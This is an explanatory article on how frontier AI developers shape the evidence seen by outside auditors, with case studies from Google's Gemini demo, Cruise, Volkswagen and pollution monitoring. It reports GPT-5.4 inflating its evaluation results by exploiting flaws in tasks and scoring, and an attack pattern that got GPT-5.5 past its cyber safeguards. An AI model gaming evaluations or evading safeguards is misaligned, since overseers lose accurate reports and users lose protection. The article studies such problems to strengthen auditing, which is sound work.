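# Curated Environments in Third-Party Audits of AI Developers, and the Access Arrangements Meant to Counter Them

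## How outside audits of AI developers work

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body checks the developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated claim or standard. Most interest so far has been in frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 several of them have let outside organisations test new models shortly before release. More recently a few have also let outsiders read internal risk reports or work inside the company for some weeks. The public learns the results mainly from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's behaviour and risks, and from reports that the testers publish.

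Outside testers can seldom inspect an AI company freely. The company gives them a model, some documents and a limited time to study both. When the audited company has selected or prepared the evidence in this way, the auditor is working in a curated environment. The conclusions that can be drawn from the audit depend a good deal on who selected the evidence and at which step.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection, monitoring

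People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to give other people assurance about them. The paper has more than forty authors, many of them from the organisations that do this work. The glossary of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is similar. It treats an evaluation as one particular test within a broader assessment that may also draw on documents and interviews.

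Suppose a company states that its new model cannot help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

An evaluator would give the model hacking tasks on a simulated network and count how many it completes. But the company's sentence could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it has the skill and its safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) keep users from getting at it. To test the first claim, the evaluator wants to run the model without the safeguards and with the best tools a capable user would have. To test the second, the evaluator needs the safeguards switched on and someone trying hard to get past them.

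The effort testers put in affects the results of both capability and safeguard tests. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so a poor score at 10 million tokens would have been weak evidence that the model could not do the task. In a safeguard test, AISI's testers found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

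An audit of the same claim starts from the company's statement. The auditor checks which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards, and how hard its testers tried. The auditor also checks whether the internal records match the published summary and whether they support the conclusion. This may involve running new tests, though sometimes the auditor can object to the company's reasoning without them. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use on which Anthropic relied gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

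An inspection is a direct look at systems, records or staff, at a time and place the inspector may choose. To check the cyberattack claim, an inspector could visit to see which filters are running on the live servers that day and ask the engineers who ran the tests what happened. Monitoring continues between inspections. A person or program keeps checking whether the company has changed the model or loosened a filter, because either change could make a previously true claim false.

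### What an auditor may examine

The obvious thing to audit is the model, but a model can have many versions. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and developers often keep adjusting a model after release. An outside tester gets one or a few of these versions. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

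The model runs inside a system that includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as a web browser, and the "harness", the software that lets a model work through a long task. A harness that tracks progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a task that it never finishes with a simpler harness. A test of the bare model and a test of the product can therefore produce different results that are both correct.

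Developers also use their own models inside the company, often before release, a practice called internal deployment. Before any customer has seen a model, a thief can steal it, or it can do damage as an autonomous agent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that external assurance largely did not cover these risks at the time.

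Finally, auditors can examine the company's decisions and records to learn who can stop a release, and what the safety committee heard about an incident and when. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early statement from a group that tests models for deception, included audits of governance, security, training design and deployment plans alongside tests of AI systems.

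Gomez and colleagues compare these objects of audit by how long the findings last and how much they cost to obtain. Findings about a model become outdated fastest, because new attack methods and model versions appear, and obtaining them requires scarce specialists. Findings about governance last longest and cost least. The comparison concerns a company's internal auditors, but the point about outdated findings applies just as much to outside auditors. Outside audits have nevertheless concentrated on the model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

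### Who does the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that safety evaluation probably has a few hundred dedicated full-time employees, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes.

The non-profits include METR, with between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, with 15 to 20. SecureBio covers biological risks, and one of its tests measures a model's ability to troubleshoot virology work. Commercial firms tend to work on security. Irregular measures how well models can hack, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. Conventional security auditors also certify some developers' information security against general business standards such as SOC 2, which predate this kind of AI and cover little that is specific to it.

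Britain's AISI is the largest of the government institutes, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. They also belong to a network that ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, set up in November 2024 to build common measurement methods. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

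METR is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free model access from them. It can afford this policy, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Other evaluators accept payment from the developer whose model they test.

### A pre-release engagement, step by step

There is no standard procedure, but the usual order of events is fairly clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from real contracts.

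The developer decides whether to invite outside assessors, which ones to invite, and which risks they will examine. The two sides then negotiate a contract, and the developer has most of the leverage. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and in one published excerpt, the confidential material includes the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers to compensate all its assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It states that no payment depends on the result.

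Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs (METR, 2026). Staff learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

The developer chooses which checkpoint auditors test, when they test it and how much access they get. By default, OpenAI provides models that it intends to release, but it provides more access when an evaluation requires it, for instance to a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse harmful requests. Brundage and colleagues found that access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch, and that the window for testing often shrinks to days.

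Evaluators have the most freedom in **tests**. They choose the tasks, run them and decide what counts as success, and that last decision can change the result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about that long. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

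The developer is still involved in this step. It advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from the model, and OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, which is sensible because the harness matters so much. But evaluators also face low query limits, and developers sometimes update the model partway through the evaluation, which spoils the earlier results.

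Sometimes outside reviewers assess a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outside reviewers to criticise the method because few organisations outside the big companies could have repeated the experiment. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

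Evaluators often have questions about a test result that only the company can answer, such as what was in the training data or whether a certain monitor runs on all traffic. The company decides what to answer and in what form. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January 2026, even the deeper engagements had produced limited documentation, one staff interview and some private attestations, which are formal statements by the company that the evaluator has not checked.

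**Draft and company review.** The evaluator drafts its conclusions, and the company then reviews them. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are reasonable things to check. But the contract clause that OpenAI published requires written approval before any publication and does not limit the grounds for withholding approval. By contrast, the four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the public report, though they could redact their own confidential information.

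The developer writes the system card and decides how much of the outside work to summarise there. The evaluator may publish a longer account, within the limits of its contract. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so readers don't know whom to ask about it. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but outside findings sometimes lead to changes. AISI and CAISI found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

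### Voluntary work on the developer's terms

Most outside audits are voluntary, and the developer can influence when they happen, what they cover and what the public gets to read. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its member firms implement third-party assessments "where appropriate". Legal duties have begun to change this in some places, notably the European Union.

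METR's record shows how much outside evaluators depend on developers' consent. Its *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels the company's role in each. Nineteen are labeled "Partnership". The three without company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are open to download. An evaluator cannot test a closed, unreleased model without the developer's agreement.

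Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators' access to the next model depends on good relations with the company, which puts implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could endanger that access. Evaluators do not always yield to this pressure, as METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report shows.

The fullest description of current practice is the survey in the same paper, which covers the field up to the start of 2026. Most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send the model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer can. Partial or full access to a model's internals was very rare. Assessments were done once, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without letting outsiders reassess them. Contracts were individually negotiated and confidential, so regulators and the public could rarely learn what an evaluator had been free to examine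 or publish. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. The survey reports no known third-party testing of Chinese models before release.

This account rests more on practitioners' experience than on a quantitative survey. The practitioners relied on that experience where published sources ran out, and many of them work for evaluators who would benefit from better access. However, sources with other interests support the main points. OpenAI confirms that its own contracts include confidentiality terms and approval of publications. In June, METR (2026) still described a snapshot assessment of a single model at its public release as the current standard.

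Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. This finding has become outdated faster than the others. OpenAI stated in May 2026 that METR and Apollo Research had used chain-of-thought access in evaluations of its models since GPT-5, and all four companies in METR's 2026 pilot provided it for their most capable internal models.

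## What makes the evidence curated

An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought sees more of that model, but the developer still chose which model to send. Such a choice, made before the auditor sees anything, is enough to make the environment curated, even if the evidence is genuine, the company's reasons are respectable, and the auditor studies the evidence very well. Her finding holds for the evidence she received, and she needs a further argument to extend it to the rest of the company.

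### Five things a company can choose

Developers run many models at once. Brundage and colleagues list the public flagship, preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, copies in a customer's own data centre, and internal research models. A developer that sends auditors the flagship is probably sending the version its safety staff have spent the most time on. The auditors may find that it refuses every request for help with a weapon and still know nothing about a partner's build with weaker guardrails.

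The developer also chooses the configuration that auditors test. They might test a model on a staging server (a private copy of the product where engineers try out changes) with a strict filter on every request. In the live product, the same model might have a web browser, a memory of earlier conversations and a looser filter. The developer might also send some users' requests to a different model at busy times.

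A company can also choose which records an auditor sees. If an auditor asks for evidence that the company tested a model's hacking skill, the company can send the finished evaluation report and leave out three runs in which the model broke into more machines than the report suggests. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can catch this cherry-picking if they have months to work, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and read its release checklists and escalation logs.

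Companies can steer interviews too. In the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, the company supplies an organisation chart and a list of key staff, and the auditor interviews key staff about governance and reporting lines. The people on such a list can probably explain the release policy accurately. But the list may leave out an engineer who saw a colleague skip a step in the policy last month and could tell the auditor about a habit of cutting corners.

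Finally, the company can choose when the audit takes place. An auditor who arrives two weeks before launch sees the filters the company has finished for customers. If employees have already used the model for two months without those filters, the auditor has missed the riskiest period. Advance notice also gives staff time to prepare what the auditor will see.

### Fraud, chance and ordinary preparation

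Financial auditors distinguish error, which is unintentional misstatement, from fraud, which is intentional deception, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. Curation need not involve either. A company that shows an auditor ten real incident reports has misstated nothing, even if it has forty more. It is fraud if someone at the company invents a report about an investigation that never took place, picks the ten mildest reports in order to deceive the auditor, or tells her that there are no others.

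A lot of curation is probably unintentional. An engineer who gets a request for evaluation results on Monday, with a deadline on Friday, will send the report that already has graphs and a summary, not a folder of half-labelled failed runs that she would first have to interpret. Brundage and colleagues point out that people easily, and often unintentionally, audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. These can be very different at an AI company, where the newest systems may carry the most risk and have the least finished documentation.

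Sampling error is a different problem from curation, and easier to deal with. Say a company has 1,000 incident reports, of which 100 are serious. If the auditor draws 50 at random, the chance that she sees no serious incident is under half a percent. She can calculate that chance and reduce it by drawing more reports. If the company picks the 50, she can't calculate it. Even 500 reports could all be mild, since the company has 900 mild ones to choose from. This is why Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs among their safeguards against selective disclosure.

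When material is removed before an auditor reads it, she has to reach her conclusion without it. Redaction in the usual sense happens later, after she has read everything she needed and written her report. Removing a trade secret from the report before publication leaves the public knowing less, but her conclusion still rests on the full evidence.

Every company also prepares for an audit in ways that nobody should object to. Staff create accounts, find a meeting room and explain how the logging system works. This helps the auditor examine the evidence but doesn't determine what that evidence will be. The distinction is sometimes blurry. An employee who writes a guide to the company's logs makes them usable, but may also steer the auditor towards the logs it explains best. Whether the auditor can open other logs matters more than whether the company wrote a guide.

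### True findings that mislead

Brundage and colleagues say an auditor makes an "abstraction error" by treating one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four versions of this error.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only the developer's most visible or best-behaved system. She might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled, unaware that employees use an internal tool that is built on a similar model and has much broader permissions. Her finding would mislead readers who took it to cover the whole company.

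Configuration drift can happen even when the underlying model stays the same. For example, an auditor might report that a model with a certain filter gave no useful help to a would-be attacker. Two weeks later, the company relaxes the filter's threshold or gives the model a new tool. The report still describes the tested configuration correctly, but customers are using another one. An auditor can also miss a mismatch on the first day if she wrongly assumes that a staging server matches the live product.

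In the third version, an auditor tests parts of a system that are safe separately but unsafe together. A model may refuse to write a piece of malware when a user asks for it in one conversation. The same user might get the pieces in two harmless-looking conversations, or put the model inside an agent that carries out a long chain of small steps. An auditor who tests only single conversations would correctly report a refusal but miss these other routes. Testing the model alone could also make the auditor too harsh on the company, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls.

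Brundage and colleagues call the last version "boundary mismatch." A security tester may correctly find that a company's public interface checks users' identities, limits their requests and monitors for abuse, while the company stores the model's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier developers.

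Even an auditor with complete freedom could make all four mistakes, but curation makes them harder to notice because she may never learn that the internal tool or the badly protected server exists. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the whole company as the subject of the audit, and to list the assumptions under which what they examined represents it. They regard abstraction errors as predictable rather than rare. This is more a judgement about how AI companies are organised than a measured rate, but such errors are easy to make in the kind of company they describe, with many models and constantly changing settings.

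### Google's Gemini video

Two well-documented cases from outside AI auditing show how curated evidence affects the people who see it. In the first, those people were the public.

Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video. To make it, Google gave the model still images and written prompts, but in the video Gemini appeared to watch through a camera, follow a ball under moving cups and answer a person's spoken questions in real time.

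Google explained much of this the same day in *How it’s Made*, a blog post for developers that described the prompts (Chen, 2023). For the cup trick, the team gave Gemini a simple written format for recording where the ball was, showed it two worked examples of a swap, and then asked about a swap it had not seen. Chen acknowledged that the model did not always get this right and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

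The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compares other scenes with Google's explanation. In one, a person squeezes a rubber duck and remarks on the squeak, and Gemini works out what the duck is made of. Someone had actually typed in that the duck squeaked. In another, Gemini appears to invent a geography game when the person asks for an idea, but the written prompt had already set out the rules and given examples of a right and a wrong guess.

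Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference that Google's Gemini video was "completely real". She said that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had disclosed that it shortened parts. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, a lawyer's note (Mon, 2024), recorded that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", but that viewers had to click "more" under the video to read that Google had reduced the delays.

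The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog run by BBB National Programs, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. Google agreed to unlist the video, so it no longer appears in search results, but people can still watch it alongside the blog post. BBB National Programs stated in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) that it had not reviewed the claims on their merits.

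So nobody ruled that Google had deceived anyone, and Hsiao's defence of the outputs may well be accurate. Viewers could still misjudge what Gemini could do, because Google had chosen the configuration and, since the cup trick sometimes failed, presumably also a successful attempt. The same footage could have been useful to an auditor who also had every prompt and a count of the failures. The blog post included many of the prompts but didn't say how many attempts failed.

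### What Cruise showed its regulators

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had a more demanding audience. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors. The lawyers had free access inside the company, but they did not interview the regulators.

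According to the lawyers, Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. At first, the longest video they had was 14 seconds long and did not include the dragging. The chief executive cut it to four seconds, showing only the other car hitting the woman. Another executive asked for a version that ended once she had landed in front of the Cruise car. Employees apparently never showed regulators either clip, and the lawyers found no conclusive evidence that any manager knew about the dragging that night. The managers were choosing footage to support the true claim that another driver had caused the first collision.

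By morning, employees had a 45-second recording from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging, and over 100 of them had learned of it before the company briefed officials that day. The company planned to play the full recording, let the video "speak for itself", and answer questions. In three of the meetings, internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and fully.

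San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the recording without technical problems. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, Cruise replayed the video up to six times, and the group discussed the dragging. The recording was good enough evidence for viewers who received it intact and had time to watch it more than once, but other officials depended on Cruise to tell them what they had missed.

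Accounts of the meeting with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still conflict. The DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. A Cruise spokeswoman told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV. An internal forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had played. More importantly, both sides' accounts agree that Cruise's staff did not tell the DMV about the dragging.

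A declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) gives a first-hand account of a phone call with the Cruise representative on the same day. By this account, he said the car had stopped immediately after the collision, did not mention the attempt to pull over, and offered no video. But Cruise's employees told the lawyers that the commission had declined an offer to see the video.

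The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that Cruise's description left out the dragging. Employees gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but the company did not correct its report, and it did not mention the dragging in a further report ten days after the accident.

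The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came later and were small for a company of this kind.

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
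| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withheld information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | False record in a federal investigation |

NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports omitted the dragging. Under the NHTSA settlement that set the penalty, Cruise also reported that it had amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details. The utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum it could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). In the criminal case, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution as long as Cruise met its obligations for three years.

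Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, but that charge concerned the written report. The evidence about the video briefings is still compatible with managers who were preoccupied with clearing their company's name and hoped the recording would show officials the rest. Whatever the managers intended, the officials who missed the dragging were badly informed.

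### Hard cases

Suppose a company repairs a serious flaw in its live product a week before an audit. Auditors can fairly report that the product no longer has the flaw, and users are better off. But if the company claims that it finds and fixes problems promptly, auditors can't check that claim without knowing how long the flaw existed, who noticed it, and whether the coming audit prompted the repair. A company that shows them the repaired product and leaves out this history has curated the evidence for its claim.

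A helpful-only model is highly artificial, since ordinary customers never use it, but it can reveal more about a model's abilities than the real product does. Because the company prepares this model, the auditor should ask how thoroughly its engineers removed the refusals. If some remain, the model will decline dangerous tasks it could perform and look less capable than it is.

Evaluators often test hacking skill in a sandbox, an isolated test network. Real networks contain forgotten accounts, reused passwords and old software, and a sandbox without them may make the model look less dangerous. Some real networks also have staff watching for intruders, and leaving those out may make the model look more dangerous. If the evaluators built the sandbox, they can repair or report these weaknesses in their test design. If the company supplied it, they are working with curated evidence and may not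 know what is missing, so they have less idea how far to trust the score, even though it could be the same in both cases.

The last case is a risk assessment that the company sends to the auditor with one paragraph blacked out. This is also curation, but the auditor can see where the gap is. The paragraph might describe how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or record that a senior researcher opposed the release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read such material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses without an adequate reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. These measures don't help if the company deletes the paragraph without marking the gap, because the auditor then has no reason to ask about it.

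## Why scheduled audits see a prepared version

Deleting a paragraph from a risk assessment is something a company might do once, for one auditor. There is also a general argument for expecting scheduled audits to flatter the companies they examine, including honest ones. It has four premises:

1. The company knows when the audit will take place and what the auditor will examine.
2. Preparing for the audit costs less than meeting the standard all year.
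3. The auditor cannot see what happens outside the agreed period.
4. The auditor depends on the company for access or pay.

A company that knows the date of an audit and can prepare with little effort has both the opportunity and a reason to look its best that day. An auditor who sees nothing of the rest of the year can't tell whether the day was typical, and if she wants the company to invite her back, she has a reason not to press the question. The audit can mislead her even if nobody intends to deceive, just as tidying the house before guests arrive can give them a slightly wrong idea of how the family lives.

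The premises hold for only some audits. The best evidence about when they hold comes from fields with a longer history of inspection than AI, such as air pollution, cars, food and hospitals.

### Knowing the date or the test

A developer knows when a pre-release evaluation will happen because it chooses when to send the model. American air monitoring is useful for studying the effect of a known date, because the monitoring dates are public and people can take advantage of them without falsifying a reading.

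Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) holds every county to a national limit on particulate matter, which is fine dust and soot. Counties over the limit face costly restrictions on new factories and can lose federal money for roads. By the EPA's 1993 figures, daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site and sampling every sixth day about $21,000, so the agency lets many sites sample every sixth day, on dates it publishes before each year begins.

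*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to study the air around 1,193 sites, in 563 counties, that were monitored every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was similar across the five unmonitored days and fell only on the monitored day.

Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and Zou found no such pattern at sites that sampled every day. The pattern was also absent at more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same calendar, but had no legal limit to meet. At the 490 six-day sites that closed, the gap then disappeared because pollution rose on the old sampling dates.

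Local governments probably contributed to this. When the air is bad, they can issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy, and a warning was about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. That amounts to roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined. The forecast may have justified every one of them, but their timing still made the air look cleaner in the official record than it was.

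A developer has more control over its safeguards than a county has over its air quality, which depends on thousands of drivers and factories. Knowing the audit date in advance could therefore have a much larger effect at an AI company, although nobody can estimate the size of that effect from a figure on air pollution.

A developer that knows an audit's date can prepare for a test of safeguards without knowing the questions, because a stricter filter improves the result whichever prompts the tester picks. Preparing for a test of skill is harder when evaluators write their own tasks, as they often do. A developer can't do much in a fortnight to change how a model handles a hacking task that its engineers have never seen.

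A company that knows a test in enough detail can prepare for it without knowing the date. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during an emissions test. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs matched the federal test procedure.

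An inspector who arrived unannounced and ran the standard emissions test would have got the same false result. Similarly, if an evaluator uses an account that an AI company can identify, or a public set of questions, the company could apply a stricter filter only to that account or those questions. Evaluators have an advantage over the emissions testers because they can write new tasks for each model instead of repeating a fixed procedure.

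Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, but the general argument doesn't depend on fraud of this kind. The case is evidence that a company can keep up such a scheme for years, though it can't be used to estimate how many companies try.

### What preparation costs

Finnish food inspectors announce some routine visits and not others. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared announced and unannounced inspections of meat, fish and dairy plants from 2016 to 2019. Inspectors give a C when something impairs food safety or misleads consumers and the plant must correct it. They gave a C in 16.2% of 828 unannounced inspections and 6.5% of 2,929 announced ones.

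The differences were largest for things that staff can fix in an hour. Failing grades for storage hygiene were 9.2 times as common without notice, and those for work clothing were 7.8 times as common. Failing grades for the plants' own sampling and testing programmes, which nobody can catch up on overnight, were only 2.2 times as common.

Inspectors did not choose at random which visits to announce, and they may have arrived without warning where they already expected trouble. That would exaggerate the total gap between announced and unannounced visits, but it would not so easily explain why notice made much more difference to whether overalls were clean than to sampling.

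The dairies earned the top grade about as often in unannounced inspections (68.1%) as in announced ones (66.1%), probably because a plant that already meets the standard has little to prepare. C grades were still about twice as common without notice, but with only 91 unannounced dairy visits, that reflects only a few cases. Zou found a similar pattern in the air data. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air was far cleaner than the limit required.

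Hospitals also prepare for scheduled audits. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital through accreditation, in which outside surveyors certify that a hospital meets set standards. Performance rose steeply before the survey and dropped right after it, when seven measures fell significantly and two rose. But the hospital kept some of the improvement, and a company that fixes something for an audit may well leave it fixed too.

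Software safeguards can also be weaker between audits than during them. Filters use computing power, slow down answers and block some legitimate requests, so the people who run a product have a standing reason to loosen them. Other safeguards depend on staff time. Somebody has to read flagged conversations, investigate incidents and write down why a release went ahead, and a busy team can neglect these jobs and then catch up in the week before an audit. Some safeguards probably do stay in place all year, because leaving a filter on may be easier than switching it on for auditors, and a company that switched it on only for audits would risk a scandal if an employee talked.

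More frequent checks are harder to prepare for. At sites that sampled every third day instead of every sixth, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. Local officials who want clean air on every third day have to intervene twice as often, and at some point it may be easier to keep the air clean all the time. Zou doesn't think the three-day schedule prevents all gaming, though, since a gap did appear at sites far from any daily monitor.

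### What happens on the other days

An auditor who arrives in June can read the logs from March, so her evidence isn't limited to the days of her visit. Financial auditors use records in this way to reach conclusions about a whole year. But she needs some assurance that the logs are complete, and some lapses leave no trace in them. If a monitor was off in March, it raised no alarms, so its log would look much like the log of a month with no incidents.

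Zou could see the unmonitored days because the counties had no control over the satellite. The satellite was cruder than the monitors on the ground, since it passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured the whole column of air above a ten-kilometre square. But it did this every day, and there was no reason to expect its errors to follow the EPA's monitoring schedule. That made it far more useful than the ground monitors, which ran one day in six, for finding out whether monitored days were typical.

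Volkswagen's scheme was exposed in a similar way. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in actual use. The regulators then found the software. A week after its first violation notice in September 2015, the EPA announced that its compliance checks would include screening for such devices.

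An outside evaluator can open an ordinary account on a public chatbot and send the same prompts on days she chooses, though the company may suspend the account for asking dangerous questions. If only employees use a model, she can examine it only when the company gives her access, and must otherwise rely on the company's records.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit finding to lapse automatically when a condition it depends on no longer holds. This would stop people from relying on an old finding, provided someone outside the company can tell when the conditions have changed.

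### Who picks and pays the auditor

The usual defence of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is that an auditor has a reputation to protect, and her approval will be worth nothing if she passes companies that later cause disasters. The Indian state of Gujarat used this system for polluting factories, and *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested it.

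Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which researchers estimated was less than the cost of taking the readings properly at most plants. The researchers inferred that auditors often skipped some readings.

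The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers put half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept her.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical team repeated a random 20% of the readings, without telling anyone which ones or when.
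- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also sent the technical team, unannounced, to a random sample of the other plants to learn what was happening under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of the audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

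Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' readings varied), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't their customer. This counts against the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest, since their reputations were the same in both cases but their reporting changed with who had hired them and whether someone might check. It is also a reason not to blame the false reports on a few dishonest auditors.

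Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. This gap is important for AI because a central fund to pay evaluators is the easiest part to copy, and nobody knows whether it would achieve much without random assignment and repeated measurements.

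The repeated measurements would also be harder to arrange. A second team can return to a chimney within a couple of weeks and expect a similar reading, but a developer may have updated its model by then. Measurement also can't settle whether a risk report supports its conclusion. Even with a central fund, evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

In one respect AI evaluators are better off than the auditors in Gujarat, who competed on price and could easily lose a plant to a more accommodating rival. Very few organisations can test a frontier model well, so a developer that drops one will struggle to find another. But while audits remain voluntary, the developer can also choose not to be audited. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between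 AI companies and audit firms.

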